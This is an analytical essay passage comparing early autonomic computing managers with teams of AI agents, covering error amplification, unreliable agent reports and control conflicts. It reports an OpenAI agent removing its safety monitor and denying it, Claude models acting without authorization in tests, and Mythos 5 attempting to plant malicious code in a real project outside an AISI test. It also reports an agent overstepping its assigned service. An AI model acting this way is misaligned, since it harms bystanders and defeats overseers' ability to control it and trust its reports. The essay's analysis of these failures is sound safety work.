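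This approach works only if the agent asks questions. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec tells models to seek clarification as needed and to check when a person might regret a request on reflection. But every question takes time, and an agent that asks about everything saves no one any work. The rule behind minimax regret is a good guide, since it treats a question as worth asking only if some possible answer would change the action. An agent about to delete a customer database has good reason to ask, because nearly any answer would change what it does, while almost no answer would change a decision to restart a test server.

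*Coding agents are guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cross the boundaries of permitted action when instructions for running software are incomplete, according to *Incident-Arena*. Guessing is harmless when the agent guesses well, but a bad guess usually leaves no trace. The 2004 autonomic manager, given an incomplete utility function, would have stopped with an error instead of guessing.

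Agents can also draw on past conversations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section of the Spec on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Memories spare people from repeating themselves, but they can go out of date, as the shop owner's answers from June did. A remembered preference is harder to notice than a written policy because no one has a reason to look through the agent's memories.

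Administrators used to have to state what they wanted, and now they have to find out what the agent assumed. The second task is probably easier, since people are good at objecting to a bad result once they see it, but they have to see it before it has consequences.

### Magnified errors

Kephart and Chess predicted fewer errors with larger effects, and their prediction applies almost unchanged to AI agents. A one-sentence instruction can lead an agent to run hundreds of commands, and a wrong assumption in the first step affects the rest.

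AI agents are more exposed to shared flaws than the older systems were, because thousands of companies use the same few models. A flaw in one model's training can affect all the companies that use it at once, even though each wrote its own instructions. Sharing a model also weakens an obvious safeguard, the critic agents that Zhang and colleagues suggested adding to review other agents' work. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 2 percent of tasks and the critic misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, 0.2 percent of tasks end badly. But if both run on the same model and half of the agent's errors come from a shared blind spot, the critic misses all of those and a tenth of the rest. Then 1.1 percent of tasks end badly, and the critic catches less than half of the errors instead of the nine tenths its designer expected.

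The other part of the prediction was that faulty goals would be hard to trace. Anyone can ask an agent why it did something, but its account can be unreliable. In the Sock Shop runs, four of the 18 recorded causes of failed repairs were missing or invented reports. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a worse case, in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An autonomic manager's log could be incomplete or hard to interpret, but the manager could not deny what was in it. Investigators of an agent's mistakes should therefore start from records that the agent cannot write to.

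### Hidden state between managers

One extra number, the processor's true frequency, was enough to stop WebSphere and the power manager from oscillating. Agents can tell each other anything in words, so they might seem never to lack this kind of information.

In the Sock Shop experiments, the group manager never touched a service itself and relied on reports from the agents below it. Zhang and colleagues recorded 14 causes of wrong task assignments: seven omissions by the group manager, five incorrect reports from below, and two wrong conclusions drawn from reports. The last two kinds, half of the total, involved mistaken information about services the group manager could not observe.

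Prose reports also become less dependable as a team grows. If each report is right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, 20 reports will all be right only 36 percent of the time. The IBM team's remedy of reading measurements directly still works. The group manager could get processor use and response times from the monitoring software, just as WebSphere eventually read the clock frequency, and use the agents' reports only for what no sensor measures.

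The harder part is what no sensor measures. An engineer could list the few variables that made up an older manager's state, but an agent's state includes the conversation so far, the output of its earlier commands and whatever it has concluded from them. In four of the recorded failures to detect or explain a fault, the output of an earlier action had misled the agent. A second agent looking at the same server could not have known this, because nothing on the server was different.

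### Agents that correct the same error

An agent that acts, waits for the effect and measures again is a slow but fairly safe feedback loop. In the Sock Shop tests, allowing a single agent up to three rounds raised the share of faults it resolved from 25 to 38 percent. The danger comes when several agents respond to the same measurement.

Suppose a store is two servers short and six agents see the alert. Each orders two, leaving the store with ten too many. If each agent then removes ten, the store ends up 50 short. In terms of the earlier equation, each agent has a K of 1, which would be ideal if it acted alone, but together they have a K of 6, so each round multiplies the error by 1 − 6, or −5. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because the same alert is likely to lead them to the same correction.

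Unlike a fixed control rule, a language model may notice after the first round that ten extra servers have appeared, guess the reason and ask the other agents what they are doing. But the pricebots show that learning about one another does not guarantee that agents settle. The proofs about those learners don't carry over directly, since they concern programs that keep updating a table of values, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed during a task. Its context does change, however. When agents remember how the others behaved last time and adjust, each one faces a changing environment, and under that condition the guarantee no longer held for pricebots.

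The reliable remedy from the older systems is that only one manager should control each setting. The Sock Shop design follows this rule by assigning one agent to each service and using a group manager to divide the work. In one run, however, an agent that was supposed to speed up the catalogue broke the rule by editing the configuration of a different service, which had no effect.

The design also allowed agents to ask one another for help without going through the group manager, but Zhang and colleagues did not implement that part. They called for tests of agents that organize themselves without a supervisor. Their experiment therefore provides some evidence that a hierarchy of agents can divide up a task, but almost none about whether agents of equal rank would reach a stable arrangement. It also left out metastable failures, in which a system stays broken after the original fault has gone,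 as happened with AWS's server leases in 2025.

Conflicting instructions raise a related problem. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within both. This order covers cases where a user asks for something the developer has ruled out. It was not designed for two departments that have equal authority and separate agents, and that both consider their own work urgent. If the agents negotiate, the outcome may depend on which one argues better. Unity's arbiter could not detect exaggerated values either, but a person could compare the two lists of numbers afterwards.

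### Actions without a list

The analogy is weakest on the range of possible actions, which matters most for safety. An autonomic manager had a fixed set of actions, and the Apache manager's changes to its two settings could not affect anything beyond one server. An agent that can write and run commands has no fixed set, so it can affect other systems, as the catalogue agent did on a small scale when it edited another service.

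Fixed limits are somewhat weaker for the same reason. Calinescu's minimum processor share and the ban on giving trading zero servers worked because the manager could not alter them, but OpenAI's agent could remove its monitor. A limit on an agent is reliable only if the agent cannot change it, and when the agent's actions are open-ended, determining what it can change takes considerable work.

The Model Spec is meant to place limits within the agent itself. Mowshowitz reports that it now includes a note that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step or taking an indirect route. This closes a gap in layered systems, where a manager can act through the managers below it. The same revision moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports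 the view of Opus, an AI model, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. Both provisions are instructions, so they restrain the agent only as far as its training has made it follow them.

### Objectives from training

In Unity, the utility function in the repository was the objective. If the arbiter made a bad choice, an engineer could find the reason in the curve or in the performance model. A language model's behavior depends on its training as well as its written policy, and training may have given it other tendencies. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec, and the March article gives several reasons. Training can lag behind the latest text or accidentally teach behavior that contradicts it. No training covers every situation. A model can also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new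 situation.

A language model resembles both Unity's queueing model, which could use a new utility function immediately, and Unity's reinforcement learner, which would have had to relearn. A user can change the language model's task immediately with a sentence. Its general tendencies, such as how far it will go to finish a task, come from training, and changing them reliably usually takes more training. OpenAI writes its Model Spec to describe behavior up to about three months ahead of its current models, so it expects some gap between the document and how those models behave.

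It can also be hard to find out where an AI model's tendency came from, whereas an administrator could correct Unity's trading curve in a minute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which its Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security tests. The company attributed them to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic later searched the training of one model, Claude Mythos 5, for the source of its biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. It found that such reasoning had become less common across its released models over time, but it could not be sure what produced the improvement.

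### Recognizing a harm and causing it

Most of the program's safeguards assumed that the problem was a lack of knowledge. Unity's arbiter, for example, shut down the trading platform because nothing in its data represented the customers. The reasoning was that a system given a description of harm could reject goals that led to it. Language models have extensive knowledge of harm, but one incident shows that this is not sufficient.

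In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing how well models could attack computer systems by having them try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 went outside the test and tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

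This looks like a familiar failure, in which a system pursues a narrow target at the expense of something the target leaves out. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation, questioned the model about it, and found less familiar behaviour. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

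The objective was therefore not missing in the way it was in Unity, because the model could state it when asked. But stating it did not control what the model did. This undermines the practice of validating a plan by asking the agent whether it is acceptable and proceeding if it says yes. A correct answer is evidence of what the agent knows, but finding out what it does requires watching it act. The answer could still be useful if a separate program could block the action whenever the agent said no.

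The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were off. Mythos 5 also did worse than other Claude models on tests of the relevant behavior, though Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. An ordinary business is unlikely to see this particular incident, but in any long task, an agent could find a reason why a known limit doesn't apply this time.

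The Model Spec now has a rule that bears on one such reason. It tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone has explicitly instructed otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. The rule is sensible because carelessness outside a simulation can injure somebody, while being careful inside one wastes only a little effort. Experiments will have to test whether models follow the rule under pressure, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a test.

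### Ten thousand agents and a proof

These findings don't mean that large teams of agents must fail. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of work for one agent. If large teams were bound to fail because of conflict and false reports, a team of this size should have failed too.

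This task was different because a computer could check the proof. A checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so an agent that reported a false result could waste other agents' time but could not get the result into the final answer. Nobody had to elicit trade-offs, because a slightly wrong proof is worth nothing and a correct one doesn't have to be weighed against cost or speed. Failed attempts also did no damage. Thousands of agents can pursue bad ideas at once without taking servers away from customers, and only one agent needs to be right. For a manager of live systems, a single bad decision, such as deleting the database, can do damage that thousands of good decisions don't make up for.

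Even here, the check covered only what someone had specified. It established that the proof was correct, but people still had to make sure that the formal statement matched the question they cared about. It also could not settle the dispute over who deserved credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

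Administrators can borrow some of this advantage by separating the parts of a task that software can check from the parts it can't. An agent that tunes a database could try a thousand configurations on a copy, using last week's recorded traffic, and a program could discard any that lose data or miss the response-time target. Mistakes on the copy would be as harmless as a failed proof. A person would then choose among the few that remain, which differ in cost and in which customers wait longest.
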